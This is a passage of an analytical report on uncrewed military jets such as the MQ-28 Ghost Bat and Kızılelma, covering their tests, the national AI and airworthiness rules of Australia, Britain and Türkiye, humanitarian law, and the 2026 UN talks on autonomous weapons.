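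The Kızılelma's use of its own radar affects how it can be controlled as well as how it performs. In the Woomera test, as Boeing describes it, the MQ-28 got its target from another aircraft, so cutting its links would probably have left it without a target. A jet that can find and track a target with its own radar can physically finish the attack without any link. Only its software and orders then stop it from firing without permission, so outsiders need to know what those orders are.

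### A year of further tests

The day after the Woomera shot, the Australian government announced about A$1.4 billion in funding to turn the MQ-28 into an operational aircraft. The War Zone reports that the money covers six improved "Block 2" jets and a Block 3 prototype. Australia already had eight early aircraft and at least three Block 2 jets on order.

In May 2026 Boeing announced that the MQ-28 had made three flights from Point Mugu, California, its first outside Australia (Boeing's *MQ-28 logs first international flights in allied airspace* (2026)). In June Boeing presented the Block 3 design, which has longer wings and an internal bay for two AIM-120 missiles or four small bombs. Boeing is also working with Rheinmetall to offer the jet to the German armed forces, with delivery planned for 2029, according to UNIAN's *Boeing представив потужний безпілотний винищувач*.

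The MQ-28 then dropped its first bomb, a GBU-39/B glide bomb, at Point Mugu. New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California* reports that it fell on target, but UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time* says Boeing didn't disclose whether it hit. Boeing also gave no test date. Portal Obronny's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat z nową, zabójczą zdolnością* dates the test to 1 December 2026, a Tuesday. That is probably the date of the announcement, which Boeing made on a Tuesday, according to Defense Daily's *In Recent Tests, MQ-28 Fires SDB, YFQ-42 Shoots AMRAAM*.

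The jet flew itself to the release point but couldn't drop the bomb until an operator at a ground station authorised it. Portal Obronny says this operator was from Boeing, whereas at Woomera the permission came from an air force plane. A company employee can reasonably approve a drop on a test range, but in a war the person who approves an attack should answer to a military commander.

Baykar has moved the Kızılelma towards service faster. In December 2025 two Kızılelmas flew in close formation, controlled by their own software, and in May 2026 one flew with crewed Italian M-346 jets, according to Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye'den dünya havacılık tarihinde bir ilk*. In July the Kızılelma hit a target with a supersonic missile and released bombs from its internal bay.

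Baykar had planned to deliver the first Kızılelma aircraft in the first quarter of 2026. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* reports that Baykar has since announced that three have entered service after 600 test and training sorties. The company didn't give the delivery date or name the branch that received them. President Erdoğan said they had joined the armed forces, according to UA.News' *Türkiye receives first three KIZILELMA unmanned fighter jets*.

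Indonesia has agreed to buy 12 Kızılelmas from 2028, with an option for 48 more. The jet can carry 1.5 tonnes and fly for about three hours. Even at 400 km/h, it would cover 300 km in 45 minutes, so it almost certainly belongs in Category I of the Missile Technology Control Regime, of which Türkiye is a member. The American decision to treat large drones like fighters makes a sale like this easier to defend.

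### Australia's controls

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to review the legality of every new weapon. In papers for UN talks in 2018 and 2019, Australia described the review as one layer in a "system of control" that runs from design and testing to the orders for a particular mission and the evaluation afterwards. The AIM-120 is an old missile, so a review of an armed MQ-28 would mostly have to examine the new combination of missile, aircraft and software. As far as public records show, Australia hasn't published such a review.

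The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop or buy AI for a weapon. Lawyers then help decide whether a review is needed and at which stages. Early advice seems important for the MQ-28. According to the air force, its team took the missile shot from idea to execution in nine months, so a legal reviewer who joined in the eighth month would have had little chance to change the design.

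The policy relies mainly on the Accountable Officer, an identifiable defence official who answers for an AI capability at its current life-cycle stage. For example, a different officer takes over when the capability moves from acquisition into service. Before the transfer, the first officer must document the capability's risks and limits and pass on that record. Officers may delegate tasks but not accountability, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

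The Accountable Officer also ensures that each system has a suitable "control model", such as a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or machines working with other machines. The policy sets no minimum level of human control for weapons. An MQ-28 that picked its own targets could therefore comply, provided that lawyers found it lawful and an officer accepted the risks. Directive 3000.09 could also permit such a weapon, but its process is more demanding because it names the senior officials who must approve many such weapons twice.

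Unlike the directive, the Australian policy also covers AI in unarmed systems. If Australia fitted its A330 tankers with Airbus's automatic boom, whose software interprets camera images, the boom would probably count as AI and need an Accountable Officer. A simple autopilot probably wouldn't count, because the policy's definition of AI, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

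In *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, Laurens Visser (2026) of the Australian Defence Force wants a firmer commitment to human decisions. Visser imagines MQ-28s flying with crewed F-35s against air defences. An MQ-28 recommends a new formation, and the F-35 commander accepts it within limits. The drones then carry out the small manoeuvres, while the commander keeps control of any lethal force. This division of work is sensible and close to what happened at Woomera.

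Visser's scenario for jammed communications is less helpful because the aircraft that lose contact are crewed F-35s, whose pilots can decide for themselves. An MQ-28 that lost contact would have no pilot aboard to decide. Visser also writes that people still pilot lethal machines "either through programming or direct input". If programming counts as human control, almost any weapon is under human control, including one that chooses its targets hours after it was programmed.

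The Defence Aviation Safety Authority, Australia's military airworthiness authority, regulates the MQ-28's flight safety. The authority's regulations sort uncrewed aircraft into open, specific and certified categories. Certified aircraft must meet requirements close to those for crewed ones, while the specific category allows riskier aircraft to fly under a permit with operating limits. The restricted area at Woomera is almost as large as England and has very few inhabitants, so limits on where a prototype may fly can provide much of the protection for people on the ground. A crewed transport with new flight software would also need the authority's approval.

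### The British rules

Britain has published more detailed rules than Australia, including separate sets for AI of every kind, for weapons and for flying.

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is an internal rulebook for the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. JSP 936 puts into practice the five principles of the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and bias and harm mitigation. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety and legal ones, and refer the most serious to senior officials or ministers. They must also test and document the AI and keep monitoring it in service.

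JSP 936 can apply to unarmed aircraft. If the Royal Air Force put machine-learned flight software in a troop transport so that one pilot could fly it, the project would need an ethical risk assessment. Directive 3000.09 would not cover that aircraft. A transport with hand-written flight software might fall outside JSP 936, but airworthiness engineers would still have to examine it because it could crash just as badly.

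The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them.

The second option is as loose as the US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a commander can set limits on time and area without picking individual targets. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, partly so that others could tell what Britain had ruled out. The government declined, so Britain's promise not to build such weapons is hard to check.

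The Military Aviation Authority regulates British military flying. Britain created it in 2010, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan that killed 14 people. The inquiry found, among other failings, that it had become unclear who was responsible for safety. The authority's rules now make named commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. They must reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable and stop flying if the remaining risk isn't tolerable.

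The authority sorts remotely piloted aircraft into open, specific and certified categories, much as Australia does. A large armed jet would almost certainly need certification to fly outside closed ranges. In 2025 General Atomics announced that the authority had certified a large drone, the Protector, which is the British version of its MQ-9B, to fly even over populated areas. But the Protector has a remote pilot who is responsible for its flight. An uncrewed wingman that takes broad orders from a busy fighter pilot fits this model less well, and the duty holder would have to establish who is responsible at each moment.

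| British rule | Armed uncrewed jet | Uncrewed transport or tanker | Transport with a reduced crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Applies if the software uses AI | Same | Same |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | Applies if the weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Legal review of weapons | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Airworthiness rules and duty holders | Apply | Apply | Apply |
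| Rules for remotely piloted aircraft | Apply | Apply | Don't apply |

The entries for transports and tankers are written for unarmed aircraft. A transport that dropped a pallet of cruise missiles would need a legal review too.

### What Türkiye has and hasn't published

Baykar has published the Kızılelma's weight, payload, sensors and test results, and Turkish officials have announced its entry into service. As far as public records show, Türkiye has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, JSP 936 or the Australian policy. It hasn't disclosed who may authorise the use of the jet's weapons or what the jet does when it loses its link. It also hasn't published the airworthiness standard that the three delivered aircraft met, although Baykar says they passed acceptance tests.

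The Turkish armed forces may still have such rules. They have flown armed drones for years and must have orders for when crews may fire. But outsiders can't check those orders, and a foreign buyer could do so only if Türkiye shared them. Türkiye also hasn't joined the First Additional Protocol, so Article 36 doesn't require it to review new weapons.

### NATO's principles and the EU's exemption

The closest thing Türkiye has to a public standard is NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, which it and the other allies adopted in 2021. The principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to AI in general, so they cover learned software in a tanker as well as in a combat jet.

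Most of these principles overlap with the British and Australian lists. Governability is more specific and calls for ways to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for example by disengaging or switching off the system. This principle is a useful test for the Kızılelma because an operator can't switch off a jet that has lost its link. A jet that automatically stops attacking when it loses its link would come much closer to meeting the principle than one that continues.

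NATO's principles are political commitments that each ally applies in its own way, and NATO can't ground a Turkish jet for breaking them. Australia isn't a NATO member, but it has endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, according to an Australian Government submission to the United Nations. That declaration isn't legally binding either.

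The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A German MQ-28 would therefore fall outside the Act, and so would an automated boom on a tanker that only refuels military aircraft. If an air force lent an AI system designed for a military transport to a civilian relief agency, the exclusion would not cover that use.

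Even then, most requirements for AI in civil aircraft would come from the EU's aviation rules rather than the Act. The exclusion's main effect is to let each EU member decide whether and how to regulate military AI. It applies equally to armed jets and unarmed tankers.

### Profile

| | MQ-28A Ghost Bat | Kızılelma |
|---|---|---|
| Control of flight | Software flies the jet; operators on the ground or in another aircraft supervise | Software assists or flies; two ground pilots for take-off and landing, one during the mission |
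| Control of the mission task | People assign the task and, at Woomera, supplied the target; software chose the approach | Its own radar can find and track targets; how much the pilot directs is unpublished |
| Control of any weapon | An operator authorised the missile shot and the bomb drop; Australian policy sets no fixed minimum of human control | Baykar hasn't identified who authorised the missile shot |
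| Worst credible failure | An attack on a friendly or civilian aircraft after a wrong track spreads between aircraft | The same kind of attack, with perhaps only the jet's own sensors to identify the target |
| Rules | Australian airworthiness rules, AI policy and weapons review; airspace rules, permission to enter foreign territory, missile-technology export controls and humanitarian law | Turkish military rules, mostly unpublished; NATO's AI principles, which aren't legally binding; airspace rules, permission to enter foreign territory, missile-technology export controls and humanitarian law |

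## International law and the talks on autonomous weapons

Türkiye hasn't published its rules for the Kızılelma's weapons, but international humanitarian law binds it, as it binds every state at war. Most of that law dates from before anyone could build an aircraft that picks its own targets. States have therefore spent more than a decade discussing in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need rules of their own.

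### Three rules for every attack

The most detailed rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions of 1977, which has more than 170 parties. The United States and Türkiye are not parties, but the protocol's three central rules still bind them as customary law, meaning practice that states generally follow because they regard it as legally required.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

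For an uncrewed aircraft that selects targets, distinction is largely a problem of identification. The A330 MRTT and the KC-46 both have airliner airframes, so on many sensors they look much like passenger aircraft. Software could use other clues, such as the route or escorting fighters. A missing transponder signal doesn't prove that an aircraft is a tanker, because an airliner's transponder can fail. Under the Protocol, an object that normally serves civilian purposes counts as civilian if there is doubt about its use. A program that must label every aircraft either "tanker" or "airliner" has no way to record that doubt. It needs a third label, "unsure", that makes it hold fire or refer the decision to a person. The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so someone has to choose one for the program.

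Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an uncrewed jet finds an enemy tanker above a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, and the falling wreckage would kill everyone within 0.02 square kilometres. The expected number of deaths is

$$0.02 \times 5{,}000 = 100$$

Two minutes later, at 230 metres per second, the tanker is about 28 km further on, over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, and the expected number of deaths is 1. Software can do this calculation easily, but it is much harder for it to work out whether 100 deaths would be excessive, because that depends on the military value of shooting down the tanker at that moment. Doing so may save a city if the tanker is about to refuel bombers, but would achieve far less if it is flying home empty on its last trip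 of the war.

The duty to take precautions would usually settle this example without that comparison. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a method and time that reduce harm to civilians, and call the attack off if they learn that it would break the other rules. If waiting two minutes has no disadvantage, they have to wait.

The duty to call off an attack is the hardest of these to fulfil when an aircraft is jammed. A commander who sends a jet into heavy jamming can foresee losing contact with it, so the sensible reading is that the commander must allow for this beforehand, by limiting where and for how long the jet may attack, or by keeping it away from places where civilians may turn up. One could argue instead that nobody breaks the rule when nobody can reach the jet, since the law demands only what is feasible.

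The Protocol's detailed rules on attacks apply to air warfare when it may affect civilians on land. In air operations more generally, it requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid harming civilians. An air battle over the open ocean therefore falls under a vaguer standard than a bombing raid, although the principle of distinction applies to both.

All these duties fall on people. An Anews explainer notes that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. That isn't automatically unlawful, but the person has to know enough about how the weapon behaves to judge that the attack will comply with the law. They have no basis for that judgment if the software behaves unpredictably, even if it makes few mistakes on average.

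### Unarmed aircraft are lawful targets

Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed aircraft, but an enemy may still lawfully shoot them down, whether or not they have a crew. A military transport is a military objective by its nature, whatever it carries. A tanker contributes even more plainly to military action, because fighters may be unable to reach their targets without it.

The people aboard can affect whether an attack is lawful. If a tanker's passengers are soldiers, their deaths don't count as civilian harm. If they are civilians fleeing the war, an attacker who knows this must weigh their lives against the advantage of destroying the aircraft. A civil freighter is initially protected from attack but can lose that protection if it is used, for example, to deliver ammunition to an army.

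An uncrewed tanker may be easier to attack lawfully in one respect. Nobody is aboard, so the proportionality calculation covers only people underneath and nearby.

### Why it matters who commands the aircraft

Under the law of air warfare, only military aircraft may carry out attacks. The Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which lawyers drafted in 1923 but states never adopted as a treaty, required a military aircraft to carry military markings and to be under the command of a member of the armed forces. In 2009, experts working with Harvard University published a manual with an updated definition. Under that definition, the armed forces must operate the aircraft, mark it as theirs and have one of their members command it, and the crew who control or preprogram it must be under regular military discipline. The manual isn't binding either, but is a respected statement of the existing law.

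The requirement of military command, which software can't hold, makes it possible to trace an attack to someone who answers to a state and can give and receive orders. It also keeps private companies from waging war. The word "preprogram" means that the people who load the mission for an aircraft such as the MQ-25 are part of its crew, even if nobody touches the controls afterwards.

A Marine lieutenant commanded the contractors operating the K-MAX helicopter on the flight that crashed in 2013. This arrangement probably satisfies the definition, since American military courts can try civilians who accompany forces in the field. It would be harder to defend if the contractors had also decided where to fly.

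If an air force paid a company by the tonne to carry supplies in the company's own drones, the drones would probably be "state aircraft" under the Chicago Convention, which classifies aircraft by their use, but not military aircraft under the law of air warfare. They could lawfully carry rations but not launch missiles, and the enemy could lawfully shoot them down. The air force would have to bring a drone under military command before arming it.

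The company's operators would remain civilians, but they could lose their protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009, civilians who drive ammunition to a firing position at the front take a direct part, but those who drive it from a factory to a port don't. By the same reasoning, a contractor who flies a drone carrying food to a quiet base probably stays protected, while one who flies ammunition to a unit in a firefight probably becomes a lawful target while doing so, even at a console 500 km away.

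Such contractors can qualify as prisoners of war if the enemy captures them, because the Third Geneva Convention lists supply contractors and civilian members of military aircraft crews among the people who accompany armed forces. But they don't have a soldier's immunity from prosecution for taking part in the fighting, and they may not realise this when they accept the job.

### Medical flights

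A military aircraft can gain special protection while it is used exclusively to carry wounded or sick people, medical staff or medical supplies. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect such aircraft on routes and at heights and times that the warring parties have agreed. The First Additional Protocol extends this protection to flights without an agreement over land that the aircraft's own side holds. Over contested ground, an aircraft without an agreement flies at its own risk, but an enemy that recognises it as a medical aircraft must still respect it. It needs the enemy's consent to fly over land that the enemy holds.

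Neither text requires a pilot aboard, so an uncrewed aircraft should be able to qualify. It can carry a red cross or red crescent and a flashing blue light. Three conditions create difficulties for the aircraft Merlin and Sikorsky are developing.

The law protects a medical aircraft only while it is assigned exclusively to medical transport. That assignment can be temporary, so a Black Hawk could deliver ammunition in the morning and evacuate casualties in the afternoon. In the 2022 Arizona test, however, the helicopter released a sling load and then collected a simulated casualty on the same flight. An enemy who has just watched a helicopter resupply a fighting unit has little reason to recognise it as a medical aircraft ten minutes later.

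Medical aircraft may not gather intelligence, but they may carry equipment that serves only navigation, communication or identification. An uncrewed one needs cameras or radar to find its landing site, and the images could also show enemy positions. The operators shouldn't pass the images on, and it would be safer if the aircraft deleted them.

**Orders to land.** An enemy may order a medical aircraft to land for inspection when it flies over contested ground or land the enemy holds. Merlin plans for its Caravan to fly on if it loses communications, so the aircraft might not follow the order, and the enemy could take it for a fake ambulance. If the software can talk to controllers, as Merlin says, it might be able to receive and follow the order by itself. But then anyone with a suitable radio could try to make an aircraft carrying a patient land, so the software would have to identify the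 speaker.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state to check whether the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The duty starts with study and development, so a state shouldn't wait until it is ready to buy before checking.

A reviewer first looks for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers, and then asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate by nature. For an uncrewed jet that picks its targets, the reviewer spends most of the effort finding out whether its users can follow the three rules on attacks under the planned conditions. The same jet may be lawful to use over an empty ocean but unlawful over a busy air route, so a good review sets limits on use as well as giving a verdict. If engineers later retrain the software that identifies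 targets, the state should review the weapon again.

Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, which include Australia, Britain, China and Russia. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the Geneva expert group in September 2026 that each state was to conduct the reviews described in the group's report "in accordance with its own obligations". It added that it did not accept the report's wording as a statement of customary law. No state has to publish its reviews, and no international body checks them.

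The Protocol doesn't define "means of warfare". The 2009 Harvard manual uses the term for weapons, weapon systems and platforms that armed forces employ for attack. An ordinary transport isn't a means of warfare in this sense, although it is a lawful target. A tanker is a closer case because an attack may depend on its fuel. But the fuel doesn't determine what a fighter hits, and a lawyer reviewing weapons would have little to examine in the refuelling equipment. An MC-130J carrying a pallet of cruise missiles is clearly a platform for attack. The MQ-25 falls between these cases when it looks for ships and sends their positions to an armed aircraft, and a careful state would review that use.

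### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it, each dealing with a kind of weapon. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft. The official date of adoption is 4 September 2026. The chair asked delegates to stop the clock that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September,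 according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its human operator.

Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record that the group understood this paragraph to apply to systems based on their capability. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. Under this reading, an uncrewed jet that can choose its own targets would fit paragraph 25 even if its air force always made a pilot choose them. In the US directive, by contrast, the category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on what people intend a weapon to do.

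In den Bosch also explained the exception for a "specific group of targets". The phrase refers to a group that the people behind the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it determines which objects to attack, the exception doesn't apply. Paragraph 25 would therefore cover a jet with orders to attack any fighter of a certain model, but not one that a pilot sends after four particular fighters. The US directive makes much the same distinction.

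Because the definition requires loss of life, it probably excludes an aircraft that can only jam radars, although the US directive covers such an aircraft. An armed jet that has so far shot down only target drones would still meet the definition if it could kill a pilot in the same way.

Unarmed aircraft are harder to classify. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari compares paragraph 25 with earlier drafts. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated" to describe the combination, which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari's example is a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The data help, but the battery can fire without them, so the station isn't part of the weapon.

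The chair said the new wording conveys the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because the parts of a modern network can change roles during an operation. The aircraft that finds one target may confirm or attack the next. If every component that could contribute counts, sensors and software that aren't weapons may need a review under Article 36. An MQ-25 that sends data to a network of autonomous missiles is a good candidate for review. One that only passes fuel seems closer to the weather station. A C-130J that flies itself and carries food is outside paragraph 25 on either reading, since it isn't working with a weapon to attack anything.

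A few days later, In den Bosch summarised the rest of the text for delegates in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This part affirms that humanitarian law applies, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, lists measures for reducing risk during a weapon's life cycle, and deals with responsibility and accountability.

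Human Rights Watch objects that the United States, Russia and others weakened the text at the end. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of systems. Without these terms, the text gives engineers less to test against. But according to In den Bosch, it still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which preserves part of what "predictability" would have covered.

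Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It said the references to control and human judgment created no new standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the text did not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. On this reading, a Kızılelma could defend itself within those limits without further human approval. If states can interpret the same text so differently, they may have agreed on less than the consensus suggests.

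### The vote in New York and the mandate for 2027 and 2028

The September text isn't binding, and the experts left the next step to a review conference in Geneva that November. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or about 55% of its parties, which is a majority but far from consensus.

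On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states. The quoted phrase also doesn't specify a binding instrument, which may explain why far more states voted for the resolution than had asked for a treaty in Geneva.

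There were two main proposals for the timetable. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference met from 16 to 20 November and finished early the next morning. It gave the experts two more years, but some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "develop" an instrument, Yeni Şafak reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The instrument is to address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

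Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said states had a mandate "to elaborate within two years" and that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions are accurate. The mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but a state that opposes a treaty can still take part for two years and then block a binding form in 2028.

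### The case for a treaty and the case against

Russia says humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it has seen no convincing argument for extra restrictions. It accepts that people must control such weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. The United States has also opposed a binding commitment. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines, and that Washington wanted the September text to be flexible about how people exercise judgment.

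Most countries want binding rules, though they differ on the details. About 100 countries supported such rules at the conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and said another round of discussion wouldn't settle what the experts had left open. In den Bosch told Reuters in March that waiting could leave states "overtaken by technological developments", according to an article carried by ThePrint.

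The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricting the rest. Stop Killer Robots, which wanted negotiations to finish within a year, would also ban systems that target people, along with any that people can't meaningfully control. Neither proposal settles how to treat an autonomous jet that attacks crewed fighters, because the fighter is an object but its pilot may well die. The Red Cross would probably restrict such a jet rather than ban it, since it has long suggested limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

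China supports a ban but defines the weapons it would cover very narrowly. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped once it starts, has indiscriminate effects, and can learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with all five would be useless to most air forces, and a jet with a working stop command would fall outside the definition. China can therefore support the ban while developing nearly all other autonomous weapons. It welcomed the September report and called for a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus.

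Britain also welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that could keep broad support. Its statement to the September meeting didn't call for a binding treaty. Türkiye went further and said the experts' work shouldn't become the basis for one.

Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already forbids deliberately shooting down an airliner, whether a pilot or a program picks the target, and firing without proper precautions. But it contains very little about the human role. It doesn't specify when a person must choose the target, how long an approval lasts, or what a jet may do after it loses its link. National policies are vague on the same points, so a treaty could be useful.

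Checking compliance with a treaty would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state could pass an inspection and then change a setting to let its jets attack without human approval. A treaty might require tamper-resistant records of every attack, though few air forces would show those to an opponent. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would also leave out some of the countries most involved in this technology. It could still bind many of their allies and customers, and a ban can influence the armies of states that never signed it, as the 1997 landmine treaty did to some extent.

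Another objection is that the talks leave out software that recommends targets to people. In AFP's *‘A moral red line’*, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy calls the talks' scope "very narrow" and says US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. A treaty limited to weapons that select their own targets wouldn't regulate how carefully people check the targets that software recommends.

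If the Geneva talks fail, supporters of a treaty could turn to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. That route would produce a treaty faster, but probably without the states that voted against the October resolution.

### Political commitments on military AI

The United States also launched the Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, which covers more than weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Australia and Britain, but Russia and China have not. The declaration calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, trained staff, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

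The Political Declaration applies to military AI capabilities in general. A state that has endorsed it should therefore test a troop transport's learned flight software and train the crew to understand its limits. The declaration would also cover an automated boom that uses AI to interpret camera images. For these aircraft, the declaration covers more than the Geneva text does, but it is voluntary and no one enforces it.

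A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 non-binding principles. The endorsers included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The principles cover human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed the document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Support for even voluntary commitments has therefore fallen, while support for a treaty has grown.

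| Rule or text | Legal force | Does it reach an unarmed transport or tanker? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | Binding on all states | Yes, when someone attacks it or uses its reports to attack |
| Article 36 review | Binding on parties to the Protocol | Probably not, unless it carries weapons or helps to find targets |
| Military command of aircraft | Rule for aircraft that carry out attacks | Only if it takes on such a role |
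| Protection of medical flights | Binding, with fuller rules for parties to the Protocol | Yes, while it does only medical work |
| CCW elements of September 2026 | Not binding | No, unless it works together with an autonomous weapon |
| First Committee resolution | Not binding | No; it only calls for talks on autonomous weapons |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Not binding | Yes, if it uses AI |
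| REAIM principles of 2026 | Not binding | Yes, where they concern military AI in general |
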